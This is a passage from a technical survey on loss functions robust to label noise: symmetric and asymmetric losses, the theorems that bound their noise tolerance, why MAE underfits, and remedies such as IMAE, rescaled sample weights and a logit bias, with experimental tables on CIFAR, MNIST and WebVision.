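Symmetric losses lose the label probabilities because they are robust to noise. Suppose an input has label +1 with probability 0.9, and uniform noise flips 30% of the labels. The recorded label is then +1 with probability 0.66. If the label probability could be recovered from a loss's minimiser, the result would be 0.9 on clean data and 0.66 on noisy data. A symmetric loss has the same minimiser in both cases, so neither number can be recovered from it. The hinge loss doesn't return probabilities either. The logistic, squared and Savage losses do, but when trained on noisy labels they return the probabilities of the recorded labels.

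A network stopped before it reaches the minimum will still give outputs between 0 and 1 that vary from input to input, but the loss gives no reason to read them as probabilities. This is a problem for any system that needs a measure of its confidence, and Charoenphakdee and colleagues single out systems that pass doubtful cases to a person. For tasks where only the order of the examples matters, they prove that a model trained with the common symmetric losses can learn to rank examples by how likely they are to be positive, provided that the training compares pairs of examples instead of scoring each one separately.

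## Noise that differs between classes or between inputs

For a symmetric loss, uniform noise shrinks the differences between classifiers' risks by the same factor, so the best classifier stays the best. If the noise rate varies, the factor varies with it and the ranking can change. Ghosh and colleagues proved in 2017 that symmetric losses can tolerate varying noise too, but only if some classifier has a clean risk of zero. Otherwise, minimising even the zero-one loss can select the wrong classifier.

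### Noise rates that vary between inputs

One of their theorems gives every input x its own noise rate eta(x), while flips still go to each wrong class with equal chance. It assumes that the loss is symmetric, that eta(x) is below (k − 1)/k at every input, and that the lowest clean risk is zero. The expected loss on the recorded label of x is then

C eta(x)/(k − 1) + m(x) L(f(x), y), where m(x) = 1 − k eta(x)/(k − 1).

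The first term is the same for every classifier, so training on the noisy labels minimises the average of m(x) L(f(x), y), which is the clean risk with each input weighted by m(x). With ten classes, m(x) is 0.89 at an input with 10% noise and 0.11 at an input with 80% noise, so a mistake on the cleaner input adds eight times as much to this average. If every available classifier makes some mistakes, training favours one whose mistakes are on the noisier inputs, even if it makes more mistakes overall.

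The zero-risk premise removes this trade-off. A loss that is never negative and averages zero must be zero at almost every input. A classifier with such a loss therefore minimises the average however the inputs are weighted, as long as every m(x) is positive.

Suppose instead that the lowest clean risk, rho, is above zero. The weighted average for f_noisy is no larger than the one for f_clean, which is at most rho because m(x) never exceeds 1. The average for f_noisy is also at least its clean risk times the smallest m(x). The clean risk of f_noisy is therefore at most rho divided by 1 − k eta_max/(k − 1), which is the bound quoted earlier. With k = 10 and eta_max = 0.8, the divisor is 1/9 and the bound is 9 rho. Under the loss 1 − p_y, a uniform guess has a risk of 0.9, so once rho reaches 0.1 the bound no longer guarantees anything better than guessing. The bound is also looser than necessary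 when noise rates are high everywhere, because the proof replaces the largest m(x) with 1. Keeping the true value gives rho times the ratio of the largest m(x) to the smallest, which is 2 rho if all the rates lie between 0.7 and 0.8.

Some losses, such as the sigmoid loss, are positive at every finite score, so their risk is never zero, even when the classifier gets every example right. For two classes, Ghosh and colleagues had shown in 2014 that a steep enough sigmoid loss needs only a weaker premise, that some classifier makes no mistakes on clean data. They write the loss as 1/(1 + e^(bz)), which approaches the zero-one loss as b grows. Beyond some value of b, it tolerates input-dependent noise below one half. The theorem does not specify how large b must be, and they suggest choosing it by cross-validation. The proof also compares the best classifier with one other classifier at a time,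 so it does not quite show that a single b works for every comparison.

### Flip rates that depend on the class

The theorem for class-conditional noise has four premises:

1. The loss is symmetric, with total C.
2. The loss on any label lies between 0 and C/(k − 1).
3. For each true class, the correct label is likelier than any single wrong label.
4. The lowest clean risk is zero.

The proof is easiest to follow for one class. Take the cat pictures from the earlier example, recorded as cat with probability 0.70, dog with 0.28 and truck with 0.02. For the loss 1 − p_y with three classes, C is 2 and the upper limit on each label's loss is 1. Symmetry allows the loss on "cat" to be replaced by 2 − L(dog) − L(truck), which turns the expected noisy loss into

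1.40 − 0.42 L(dog) − 0.68 L(truck).

The numbers 0.42 and 0.68 are the correct label's leads over the two wrong ones, and premise 3 makes them positive. The noisy risk therefore falls as the losses on the wrong labels rise, and premise 2 caps each of those losses at 1. The last step needs premise 4. A classifier with zero loss on "cat" has losses on the other two labels that add up to 2, so both must equal 1. No other classifier can have a lower noisy risk, and any with the same noisy risk must also have zero loss on the true label.

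The argument fails without the limit in premise 2. A prediction with losses of 0.2 on cat, 0 on dog and 1.8 on truck, which also add up to 2, favours dog. Yet its expected loss on noisy labels is 0.176, lower than the 0.30 for the correct prediction.

Under premise 3, more than half of a class's labels can be wrong if the errors are spread over several classes. The premise does not hold in the test where Patrini and colleagues moved 60% of the labels to one similar class. The proof does not rely on all examples of a class having the same flip rates, so it also covers input-dependent noise, whether or not the flips are spread evenly, as long as the correct label is the most likely one at each input.

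Ghosh and colleagues call the zero-risk condition "restrictive", but they found that MAE performed fairly well even though they did not check whether the condition was met. They drew random transition matrices that satisfy premise 3, trained on the corrupted labels and tested on clean ones. All the data sets below except the first two are text.

| Data | MAE, no noise | MAE, noisy | Squared error, noisy | CE, noisy |
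|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2% | 97.1% | 85.1% | 57.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 78.1% | 61.4% | 62.5% | 49.0% |
| RCV1 news | 87.3% | 85.9% | 83.2% | 74.2% |
| IMDB reviews | 88.1% | 83.8% | 78.7% | 78.6% |
| Reuters newswire | 80.8% | 65.4% | 43.8% | 49.7% |
| 20 Newsgroups | 78.9% | 67.7% | 55.2% | 56.3% |

MAE loses at most 4 points on the three data sets where its accuracy without noise is above 85%, and 11 to 17 points on the other three. This is roughly what we would expect from the zero-risk premise, but six data sets with different networks are weak evidence for it.

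### When the classes overlap

In many problems no classifier can be right every time, because identical inputs can have different true labels. A small example shows what then goes wrong. Suppose people are split equally between groups A and B, and a classifier sees only the group. The true share of positives is 0.6 in A and 0.4 in B. The flip rates are e+ = 0.4 and e- = 0.1.

In A, the share of positive labels becomes 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.40. In B it becomes 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.30. Only four rules are possible:

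| Rule | Error on clean labels | Error on noisy labels |
|---|---|---|
| Positive in A, negative in B | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Negative everywhere | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Positive everywhere | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Negative in A, positive in B | 0.60 | 0.55 |

The zero-one loss is symmetric and bounded, and labels in both classes are more likely to be correct than wrong. Only the zero-risk premise fails, yet minimising the risk on noisy labels selects a rule no better than a coin toss. The fallback bound is 0.4/(1 − 0.8) = 2, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. More data or a larger model would not help, since the table already lists every rule with its exact risk.

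With these flip rates, the majority noisy label is wrong for any group whose true share of positives is between 0.5 and 0.8. The noisy share is e- + (1 − e+ − e-) times the true share, so a true share of one half corresponds to a noisy share of (1 − e+ + e-)/2, which is 0.35 here. *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) gives this as the correct threshold for class-conditional noise. A model trained with CE would output 0.40 for A and 0.30 for B, so moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.35 would correct its predictions. Moving the threshold cannot correct a model trained with MAE or the sigmoid loss, because both noisy shares are below one half and the minimiser therefore gives the two groups the same score.

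A symmetric loss can instead be corrected during training. Ghosh and colleagues (2014) multiply the loss on every example labelled −1 by (1 − e+ + e-)/(1 + e+ − e-), which is 0.54 in this example. The noisy risk then has the same minimiser as the clean risk, even if the minimum clean risk is not zero. But both corrections require the difference between e+ and e-, which is part of the estimate that these losses were meant to avoid. Peer loss, covered later, is an attempt to do without it.

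Ghosh and colleagues also argue that the zero-risk premise is less restrictive than it looks. One can define the true label of an input as its likelier label, which removes the overlap, and treat all other labels as input-dependent noise. This works when the noise is mild. In the two-group example, this definition makes "positive" the true label for everyone in A, so 60% of the recorded labels in A are wrong. Zero risk is now possible, but the theorem still does not apply because that noise rate is above one half.

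### Balanced error and ranking

For two other performance measures, the classifiers that do best under class-conditional noise also do best on clean data, even when the classes overlap. The balanced error rate (BER) is the average of the error rates on positives and negatives. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) is the probability that a random positive gets a higher score than a random negative. Neither measure depends on how common the two classes are.

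Let alpha be the share of true negatives among the examples labelled +1, and beta the share of true positives among those labelled −1. Class-conditional flips choose at random within a class, so the examples labelled +1 are simply a mixture of typical positives and typical negatives. If a classifier's true error rates are FN on positives and FP on negatives, its error rate on the examples labelled +1 is (1 − alpha) FN + alpha (1 − FP). On those labelled −1 it is (1 − beta) FP + beta (1 − FN). Averaging the two gives

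BER_noisy = (1 − alpha − beta) BER + (alpha + beta)/2.

Menon and colleagues prove this relation and the same one for AUC. If alpha + beta is below 1, noise does not change the ranking of all classifiers.

In the two-group example, alpha is 0.14 and beta is 0.31. The correct rule has a BER of 0.40 on clean labels and 0.445 on noisy ones. Predicting negative everywhere has a BER of 0.50 on both, so BER selects the correct rule. The rule with the lowest BER predicts positive wherever the share of positives is above the overall share. Counting the noisy labels gives an overall share of 0.35.

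The count gives the right threshold for ordinary error here only because the true classes are equally common. If one person in ten were truly positive, the rule with the lowest BER would predict positive for a group with 30% positives, and would be wrong about most of its members. That may suit a screening test, but it does not minimise the number of mistakes. Menon and colleagues also show that BER is the only weighted sum of the two error rates whose values on clean and noisy labels have a straight-line relation for every alpha and beta. Ordinary error has such a relation only in special cases, such as uniform noise.

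These results concern error rates, but training needs a smoother loss. Charoenphakdee and colleagues showed in 2019 that when a loss l(z) replaces the errors, the noisy balanced risk equals (1 − alpha − beta) times the clean one, plus an extra term made of averages of l(z) + l(−z). For a symmetric loss, that sum is a constant K, so the extra term is K(alpha + beta)/2 and the minimiser does not change. For other losses, the extra term depends on the classifier and can change the minimiser. The same holds for AUC, with the loss applied to the difference between two examples' scores. Charoenphakdee and colleagues credit the BER result to earlier work by van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson and extend it to AUC.

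Training for BER requires only giving equal weight to the average loss on examples labelled +1 and the average loss on those labelled −1. In the two-group example, this gives each negative label 0.35/0.65 = 0.54 times the weight of a positive one, the same factor that Ghosh and colleagues compute from the noise rates. If the true classes are known to be equally common, this weight can therefore be found without knowing the noise rates.

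Charoenphakdee and colleagues also measured AUC in their experiments comparing the sigmoid and savage losses. They trained each network, which had one hidden layer, on 500 examples labelled positive and 500 labelled negative, without using the noise rates. On clean labels, the losses performed about equally well. The table gives the average AUC over 20 runs, multiplied by 100, at the same noise level as before (alpha = 0.35 and beta = 0.45). With this much noise, even a perfect ranking would score only 60 on the noisy labels.

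| Data | Sigmoid | Unhinged | Logistic | Savage | Hinge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase | 86.0 | 90.9 | 79.2 | 80.1 | 77.7 |
| Waveform | 90.9 | 91.7 | 82.3 | 80.1 | 79.8 |
| Twonorm | 98.0 | 99.6 | 88.3 | 82.7 | 83.9 |
| Mushroom | 97.8 | 97.2 | 89.0 | 88.1 | 82.2 |

The two symmetric losses do best on every data set. The hinge loss is a poor comparison because, as Charoenphakdee and colleagues note in their 2021 review, minimising it over pairs does not in general give the best ranking even on clean data. Their lead over the logistic loss is more informative. The logistic loss also works in theory, since a model that estimates the noisy probabilities well ranks the inputs correctly, but 1,000 examples with labels this noisy are few for estimating probabilities. Symmetry does not protect completely against noise. When a convolutional network learned to tell airplanes from horses in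 CIFAR-10, the sigmoid loss's AUC also fell during training, though more slowly than the AUC of the losses that gain nothing from symmetry.

Input-dependent noise can make BER and AUC rank a worse rule above a better one. Suppose that in the two-group example the noise flips 40% of the positives in A and no other labels. The share of positive labels is then 0.36 in A and 0.40 in B, so the rule that is wrong 60% of the time comes out better on both measures. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026) estimates the best achievable values of the two measures from corrupted probability labels, but its model excludes arbitrary input-dependent corruption, and it leaves BER with more than two classes to future research.

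### Requiring only that the correct label be the likeliest

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Asymmetric Loss Functions for Learning with Noisy Labels*, start from the noise premise and ask which losses it suffices for. At a given input, let w_1 to w_k be the probabilities of the k recorded labels, and suppose that one of them is strictly the largest. A loss is asymmetric for these weights if the prediction that minimises

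w_1 L(f(x), 1) + ... + w_k L(f(x), k)

puts all its probability on the class with the largest weight. The name has nothing to do with class-conditional noise, which many papers call asymmetric noise. MAE meets the condition for all such weights. CE does not, because its minimiser reproduces the weights.

For losses that depend only on p_y, the paper uses an asymmetry ratio to measure how close a loss comes to being asymmetric. When some probability moves from one class to another, the loss falls on the class that gains it and rises on the class that gives it up. The asymmetry ratio is the smallest possible value of the fall divided by the rise. It is 1 for MAE and 0 for CE. A loss is asymmetric if its asymmetry ratio, multiplied by the largest weight over the second largest, is at least 1.

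This admits losses that symmetry excludes, including some that are convex in p_y. One is e^(−p_y/*a*), whose ratio is e^(−1/*a*). If 40% of a class's labels move to one other class, the correct label is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as likely as the wrong one, and *a* must be at least 2.5. With 80% uniform noise over ten classes, the correct label is 2.25 times as likely as each wrong one, and *a* must be at least 1.2. Choosing *a* therefore requires some knowledge of how much more likely the correct label is than the others. *Joint Asymmetric Loss for Learning with Noisy Labels* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a modified squared error with a similar parameter, which must be at least 9 for 80% uniform noise over ten classes. Only for losses with a ratio of 1 or more, such as MAE, is it enough that the correct label is the most likely one.

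Zhou and colleagues prove that a loss is noise-tolerant if it is asymmetric for the noise at every input. The theorem also assumes that the classes do not overlap and that the network can minimise the loss at every input at once. This assumption plays the same role as zero clean risk, so the theorem still does not cover the two-group example. The proof for class-conditional noise already covered bounded symmetric losses whenever the correct label is the most likely one, so the new condition mainly widens the choice of losses.

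Zhou and colleagues support the assumption that the correct label is the most likely one at every input by citing reported noise rates of 8.0% to 38.5% in real data sets. These rates are averages over whole data sets, so a data set with 8% wrong labels may still contain a group of pictures that almost everyone mislabels. Such groups are likely, given Wei and colleagues' finding that human errors depend on the picture. Zhou and colleagues also argue that, without other information, any method that succeeded where wrong labels dominate would fail where correct ones do. This explains why the assumption is needed but doesn't show that it holds. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) still requires clean labels to dominate for both symmetric and asymmetric losses to tolerate noise. CORES, covered later, instead tries to filter out wrongly labelled examples.

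Meeting the premise is not enough in practice either. Zhou and colleagues tested two of their losses, AUL and AGCE, on CIFAR-10 with class-conditional flips. AUL is a power of a − p_y and AGCE is a power of a + p_y, both shifted and scaled to fall to zero at p_y = 1. The numbers are test accuracies averaged over three runs.

| Loss | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
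| CE | 87.6% | 83.3% | 79.3% | 74.7% |
| AUL | 90.2% | 88.2% | 84.9% | 56.3% |
| AGCE | 88.1% | 86.7% | 83.6% | 60.9% |

At 40% noise the correct label is still the most likely one, yet both losses fall far below CE. MAE does no better, reaching 57.9% in the experiments of Wang and colleagues. On MNIST with 40% flips, AUL and AGCE both stay above 98% while CE drops to 82.3%, so the noise alone does not explain their low accuracy here. Zhou and colleagues attribute it to underfitting and limited tuning. Because the correct label has only a small lead, moving all the probability from the wrong class to the right one lowers the expected value of the loss 1 − p_y by only 0.2, which gives training a weak signal on harder images.

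AGCE did better on real label noise. On the first 50 classes of WebVision, it reached 69.4% accuracy, the highest of the six losses compared. The others scored between 61.8% and 67.1%.

### Labels flipped on purpose

If an attacker corrupts a random selection of labels and also picks the wrong labels at random, the noise is uniform and the theorem for uniform noise applies. But attackers usually choose which examples to corrupt. If an attacker relabels every picture of a cat with a red collar as a dog, the noise rate for those pictures is 1, even if they make up only 1% of the data. The correct label is then no longer the most likely one for those pictures. In the formula for input-dependent noise, m(x) becomes −1/(k − 1), which is negative, so a symmetric loss rewards the model for getting them wrong, however low the overall noise rate is.

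In *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020), Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues point out that attackers can also choose which labels to flip to exploit the weaknesses of a particular learning algorithm, which makes robustness harder to achieve in theory and in practice. *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (2018) describes an attack that greatly reduces the accuracy of linear classifiers, and a defence that uses each example's nearest neighbours to find suspicious labels. Rosenfeld and colleagues cite later evidence that such defences often fail against a strong attacker.

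Their own defence makes no assumption about how the data are distributed. Imagine training many classifiers, each on a copy of the data in which every label has been flipped at random with probability q, and letting them vote on a test example. If the attacker changes only a few labels, the random copies look much the same as before, so a large enough majority cannot be overturned. When the winning class has a share v of the votes, one version of the guarantee covers any r changed labels with

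r ≤ log(4v(1 − v)) / [2(1 − 2q) log(q/(1 − q))].

When one class gets 99% of the votes, this protects against 4 changed labels at q = 0.3 and 80 at q = 0.45, but heavier random flipping makes such large majorities rarer. For linear classifiers, the method calculates a bound on the vote without training the many copies. In telling dogs from fish, it guaranteed 81.3% accuracy against an attacker who could push an undefended classifier below 1%. The protection reduces accuracy somewhat when nobody attacks. On MNIST images of the digits 1 and 7, the defended classifier reached 94.5%, compared with 99.1% for the undefended one.

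## Why symmetric losses underfit clean data

The theorems above describe the classifier at the minimum of the loss. They don't guarantee that training reaches that minimum, and with MAE it often doesn't, even when every label is right. In *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, Zhang and Sabuncu (2018) trained networks on clean CIFAR-100 with MAE and with CE. The best test accuracy with MAE in 2,000 epochs, or passes through the training data, was 38.29%. With CE, the network reached 39.92% after 7 epochs.

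### How hard each example pushes

Gradient descent changes a network's parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. The loss depends on the parameters through the scores s_1 to s_k, so its derivatives with respect to the scores determine how strongly an example affects the update. Under softmax, p_y changes at the rate p_y(1 − p_y) as s_y rises, and at the rate −p_y p_j as the score s_j of another class rises.

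The derivative of CE with respect to p_y is −1/p_y. Multiplying by the two rates gives the derivatives of CE with respect to the scores:

−(1 − p_y) for s_y, and p_j for every other score.

For MAE, taken here as 1 − p_y, the derivative with respect to p_y is −1, which gives

−p_y(1 − p_y) for s_y, and p_y p_j for every other score.

Each MAE derivative is the CE derivative times p_y. Both losses therefore push the scores in the same direction, raising the label's score and lowering the others in proportion to their probabilities. They differ only in the sample's weight, which is 1 − p_y for CE and p_y(1 − p_y) for MAE.

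*A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions* (Ou and Zhang, 2023) shows that the gradient of any loss that depends only on p_y is a sample weight times the gradient of a soft margin, log(p_y/(1 − p_y)). The margin is positive when p_y is above one half. The CE weight is close to 1 for an example the network gets badly wrong and falls steadily as p_y rises. The MAE weight is close to zero when p_y is near 0 or 1 and peaks at 0.25 when p_y is one half.

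An untrained network gives each of the k classes a probability of about 1/k, so the number of classes determines where training starts on these curves. The last two columns of the table show the time needed to reach p_y = 0.5, in arbitrary units, under the simplifying assumption that training moves an example's soft margin directly, at a speed equal to the sample weight.

| Classes | Starting p_y | CE weight | MAE weight | Time with CE | Time with MAE |
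|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 3.1 | 13 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 5.6 | 108 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 7.9 | 1,013 |

The time grows with the logarithm of the number of classes under CE, but roughly in proportion to the number of classes under MAE. These times are only indicative, because examples in a real network share parameters. Typical examples also start with a slightly lower p_y than the table assumes, because the initial scores vary at random. Ou and Zhang give an average starting soft margin of −5.1 on CIFAR-100, which corresponds to a p_y of 0.006.

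### Accuracy on clean labels

Ou and Zhang trained the same networks with different losses on clean labels, after scaling each loss so that its largest possible sample weight was 1. Normalised cross-entropy (CE) divides the CE on the label by the sum of the CE over all labels, which makes it symmetric. The numbers are averages over three runs.

| Loss | CIFAR-10, training | CIFAR-10, test | CIFAR-100, training | CIFAR-100, test |
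|---|---|---|---|---|
| CE | 99.98% | 92.96% | 99.97% | 71.02% |
| AUL | 99.93% | 91.80% | 88.19% | 59.62% |
| AGCE | 99.83% | 92.88% | 66.99% | 51.33% |
| Normalised CE | 99.92% | 91.17% | 31.64% | 29.67% |
| MAE | 98.67% | 91.93% | 10.32% | 9.85% |

On CIFAR-10, the losses are within two points of each other on the test set. On CIFAR-100, a network trained with MAE fails to fit even the training examples. The same network fits nearly all of them when trained with CE, so it is large enough.

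Normalised CE underfits for a different reason. Its gradients start large but shrink quickly. Pushing the other classes' probabilities towards zero raises the CE on those labels, which enlarges the denominator and lowers the loss. The larger denominator also makes all later gradients smaller.

### Competing explanations

Zhang and Sabuncu explained the slow training by comparing derivatives with respect to p_y. The CE derivative contains the factor 1/p_y, which emphasises difficult examples. MAE lacks this factor, so in their words it "treats every sample equally", which they say slows training. But this equal treatment applies only to changes in p_y. When p_y is tiny, changing the scores barely moves it, so difficult examples have very little influence on the parameters under MAE.

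Wang, Hua and colleagues (2019), in *IMAE for Noise-Robust Learning*, made this correction by working with the scores. They observed that MAE gives the most weight to uncertain examples, those with p_y near one half, and argued that it underfits because its weights vary too little. If p_y were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the variance of the weights would be 0.09 for MAE and 0.33 for CE, in their scaling. IMAE replaces the MAE weight with e^(T p_y(1 − p_y)), which varies more as T increases. On clean CIFAR-100, IMAE reached 69.2%, against 70.0% for CE and 8.2% for MAE.

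IMAE works, but its reported results contradict the explanation. At T = 0 every example has a weight of 1 and the variance is zero, yet on clean CIFAR-10 the network fitted the training data and scored on the test set about as well as it did with T up to 8. This result also counts against the idea that treating examples equally causes underfitting. Every version of IMAE does, however, raise the weight at the start of training. With 100 classes and p_y = 0.01, the weight is between 1 and 1.1 for any T from 0 to 8, compared with 0.04 for MAE in the same scaling. The assumption that p_y is spread evenly hides this difference, because in a new network with 100 classes almost every p_y is close to zero.

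Ma and colleagues proposed another explanation in 2020. They distinguished active losses, which act only on the labelled class, from passive losses, which also act explicitly on the other classes, and attributed underfitting to a poor balance between the two. Ou and Zhang object that MAE fits both descriptions. It involves only the labelled class when written as 1 − p_y, but the sum of the absolute errors over all classes, which involves every class, is the same function multiplied by 2.

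A symmetric loss can come close to CE on clean data. The unhinged loss is symmetric, and in the experiments of Lemire Paquin and colleagues it came within three points of CE on clean CIFAR-100, while MAE reached only 16.7%. The derivative of the unhinged loss with respect to s_y is −(1 − 1/k) at every prediction, so its sample weight with 100 classes is always 0.99. This loss is a counterexample to the common view that symmetry itself is too strict, which *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* still gives as the reason MAE is hard to train. Losses without symmetry can also underfit badly. With poorly chosen parameters, AUL and AGCE fitted only 9.2% and 3.8% of the clean CIFAR-100 training examples in Ou and Zhang's experiments.

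Lemire Paquin and colleagues also mix the two symmetric losses. Their alpha-MAE is (1 − alpha) times the unhinged loss plus alpha times k(1 − p_y). It remains symmetric, and its sample weight is 1 − 1/k for any alpha when the initial predictions are uniform. It reached 74.0% on clean CIFAR-100. Part of the gain may come from rescaling the scores, which they also did for the unhinged loss.

The small starting weight, which Ou and Zhang identify as the cause of MAE's underfitting, therefore fits the evidence best. It explains why the number of classes matters so much and why losses with a larger starting weight succeed whether or not they are symmetric. It does not explain why normalised CE underfits, because that loss's weights start high.

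Wang and colleagues tried to compensate for the small weights by multiplying the loss by a large constant, but this did not work. With 100 classes, the MAE weight grows from 0.0099 to 0.25 as p_y rises from 0.01 to one half, so a multiplier that made the first steps large enough would make later steps about 25 times larger. *Enhancing Noise-Robust Losses for Large-Scale Noisy Data Learning* (2023) warns in its appendix that multiplying a bounded loss by 100 would probably cause exploding gradients, meaning updates so large that training breaks down.

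The optimiser Adam partly avoids this problem by dividing each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. Zhang and Sabuncu used Adam, which may be why they got 38% accuracy from MAE on clean CIFAR-100. Four other groups, using stochastic gradient descent with momentum, got between 4% and 17%. But Adam does not change the relative weights of examples within a batch. Under MAE, an example that starts at p_y = 0.05 has nearly five times the weight of one at 0.01, although the model has more to learn from the second.

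The number of classes also affects how much a low MAE value guarantees. *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions* (2023) bounds the excess error rate by the excess risk times a constant that depends on the number of classes, k. For the loss 1 − p_y, a constant of k is enough because the predicted class always has a probability of at least 1/k. When every input has only one possible true label, a constant of 2 is enough for any k, because a wrong prediction gives the true label a probability of at most 1/2. Both bounds concern how low the loss must go to guarantee a given error rate, but MAE on CIFAR-100 barely starts to fall.

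### Adapting the weights to the number of classes

Ou and Zhang tested their explanation by directly changing the weights that examples receive at the start of training. They kept the direction of each example's gradient and changed only the soft margin used to compute its weight. On CIFAR-100, one version multiplies every soft margin by t/5.1 and the other adds 5.1 − t, where the user chooses t. Both move the average starting margin from −5.1 to −t. With t = 2, the MAE weight of an example at the average starting margin rises from 0.006 to 0.105.

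Once the network has learned an example, the two versions weight it differently. At a soft margin of 2, where p_y is 0.88, multiplication gives a weight of 0.22 and addition gives 0.006. With addition, the network therefore stops learning correct examples early, which Ou and Zhang suggest is why addition did worse. On clean CIFAR-100, it reached about 69%, against 71% for multiplication. The table shows test accuracy on CIFAR-100 for the multiplied version, with CE results that Ou and Zhang took from Zhou and colleagues.

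| Labels | CE | MAE | MAE, rescaled weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 71.3% | 3.7% | 71.0% |
| 40% uniform noise | 39.9% | 1.3% | 60.6% |
| 80% uniform noise | 7.6% | 1.0% | 24.4% |
| 40% class-conditional noise | 40.2% | 2.5% | 44.5% |

They also varied the number of classes, using subsets of WebVision with 50, 200 and 400. Plain MAE scored 3.68%, 0.50% and 0.25%, and the last two match random guessing. With rescaled weights, MAE scored 66.7%, 71.9% and 71.9%, slightly above CE each time. These were single runs, but the differences from plain MAE are far too large to be chance.

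This fix has two drawbacks. First, choosing t well requires some knowledge of the noise, or a validation set. Ou and Zhang tuned t separately for each kind and level of noise, and the best value rose from 2.0 on clean labels to 3.0 at 60% uniform noise. Second, the rescaled loss is no longer symmetric, so the theorem for uniform noise does not cover it. With 100 classes and t = 2, its values summed over all labels are about 86 for a uniform guess and 99 for a fully confident prediction. Ou and Zhang leave the theory of the rescaled loss to future work.

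Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2025), in *Enhancing Noise-Robust Losses for Large-Scale Noisy Data Learning*, reached a similar diagnosis by comparing an untrained network's scores with the range in which a loss has a noticeable gradient. For MAE, the two overlap with 10 classes but hardly at all with 1,000. Their remedy, the logit bias, adds a constant to the labelled class's score only during training. Adding a constant to s_y adds the same constant to the soft margin, so the logit bias is Ou and Zhang's addition in another form. The two constants for clean CIFAR-100 are also close, at 3.1 and 3.0.

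Staats and colleagues choose the bias so that the labelled class starts with an average probability of 0.15. This gives 0.5 for 10 classes, 3.0 for 100 and 5.2 for 1,000, without any information about the noise. On clean CIFAR-10, a bias of 0.5 raised MAE from 84.9% to 91.3%, the same as CE. With 40% of the labels replaced at random, it raised MAE from 74.1% to 87.3%, while CE reached 65.7%. The results on CIFAR-100 were more mixed:

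| Loss | Clean | 20% noise | 40% noise | 60% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CE | 75.9% | 63.1% | 46.5% | 24.7% |
| MAE | 6.8% | 4.9% | 2.5% | 1.7% |
| MAE, bias 1.5 | 74.8% | 68.3% | 55.7% | 35.5% |
| MAE, bias 3.0 | 76.5% | 61.1% | 44.2% | 26.5% |

The calculated bias of 3.0 gives the best accuracy on clean labels but loses almost all of the robustness. Halving it lowers accuracy on clean labels by less than two points and raises accuracy at 40% noise by more than 11. Accuracy at 20% noise stayed between 67.9% and 68.4% for biases from 1.3 to 1.7, so the exact value is not critical. But the rule based on the number of classes gave a bias above this range, and Staats and colleagues acknowledge that it tends to give too large a value.

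On the full 1,000 classes of WebVision, a constant bias of 5.2 raised MAE's accuracy to 58.7%, compared with 62.6% for CE. A network trained with such a large bias is underconfident once the bias is removed. Lowering the bias in steps from 5.2 to 2.3, and repeating this cycle three times during training, raised accuracy to 62.7%. Three other noise-robust losses scored between 1% and 13% on WebVision with settings carried over from CIFAR-100. With a bias or recalculated settings, all three reached at least 62%, so the same diagnosis applies to them as to MAE.

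### The same small weight protects against wrong labels

Suppose a partly trained ten-class network, shown a picture of a cat, assigns probability 0.9 to "cat" and 0.011 to each other class. If the recorded label is "cat", the sample weight is 0.1 under CE and 0.09 under MAE. If the label is "truck", the weights are 0.99 and 0.011. The wrong label thus gets about ten times the weight of the right one under CE, but only about an eighth of it under MAE.

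At the start of training, correctly and wrongly labelled examples have the same weight. p_y then rises faster for the correctly labelled ones because similar images mostly share a label, so their gradients add up, while the gradients from scattered wrong labels partly cancel. MAE widens the gap, since an example's weight grows as p_y rises towards one half and shrinks as p_y falls. In Ou and Zhang's training runs on CIFAR-10 with 40% uniform noise, the soft margins of wrongly labelled examples rose throughout training under CE and fell under MAE.

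But a correctly labelled example that the network has not yet learned also has a small p_y. A loss that depends only on p_y must give it the same weight as a wrong label with the same p_y. In an untrained network with 100 classes, p_y is small for every example, so the low weight that makes MAE robust to wrong labels also slows training.

Wang and colleagues measured both effects using a 56-layer network on CIFAR-10 with 40% uniform noise. The first two columns show how often the trained network's prediction matched the recorded label.

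| Loss | Wrongly labelled training examples | Correctly labelled training examples | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CE | 75.0% | 96.2% | 63.3% |
| MAE | 8.1% | 74.3% | 66.9% |
| IMAE, T = 8 | 6.5% | 93.1% | 81.5% |

MAE avoids fitting most of the wrong labels but also fails to fit a quarter of the right ones. The IMAE row shows that the weight at low p_y does not need to be close to zero. At T = 8, it is about a seventh of the peak weight, which is large enough to learn from correct examples and small enough to leave the wrong ones mostly unlearned, at least with ten classes. A logit bias is less selective because it multiplies the odds p_y/(1 − p_y) by the same factor for right and wrong labels. That factor is 20 for a bias of 3.0, which helps explain why it overfitted on CIFAR-100.

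Ou and Zhang also compared the average weight of correctly labelled examples with that of wrongly labelled ones over the whole of training. On the worst set of CIFAR-10N, the ratio was 0.53 for CE, whose accuracy fell 28.5 points from its level on clean labels, and 1.32 for MAE, whose accuracy fell 10.4 points. The ratio is only a rough guide to the fall in accuracy, since AGCE had a ratio of 1.28, almost as high as MAE's, but lost 21.7 points.

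A loss can also be robust without relying on small weights. Lemire Paquin and colleagues point out that the unhinged loss works in the opposite way, by maintaining the gradient from examples that the network already classifies correctly. As in the two-class case, it relies on each wrong class receiving fewer labels than the true one. Alpha-MAE combines the two approaches and reached 65.9% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with 40% uniform noise, against 59.9% for the unhinged loss and 7.3% for MAE.

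## Generalised cross-entropy

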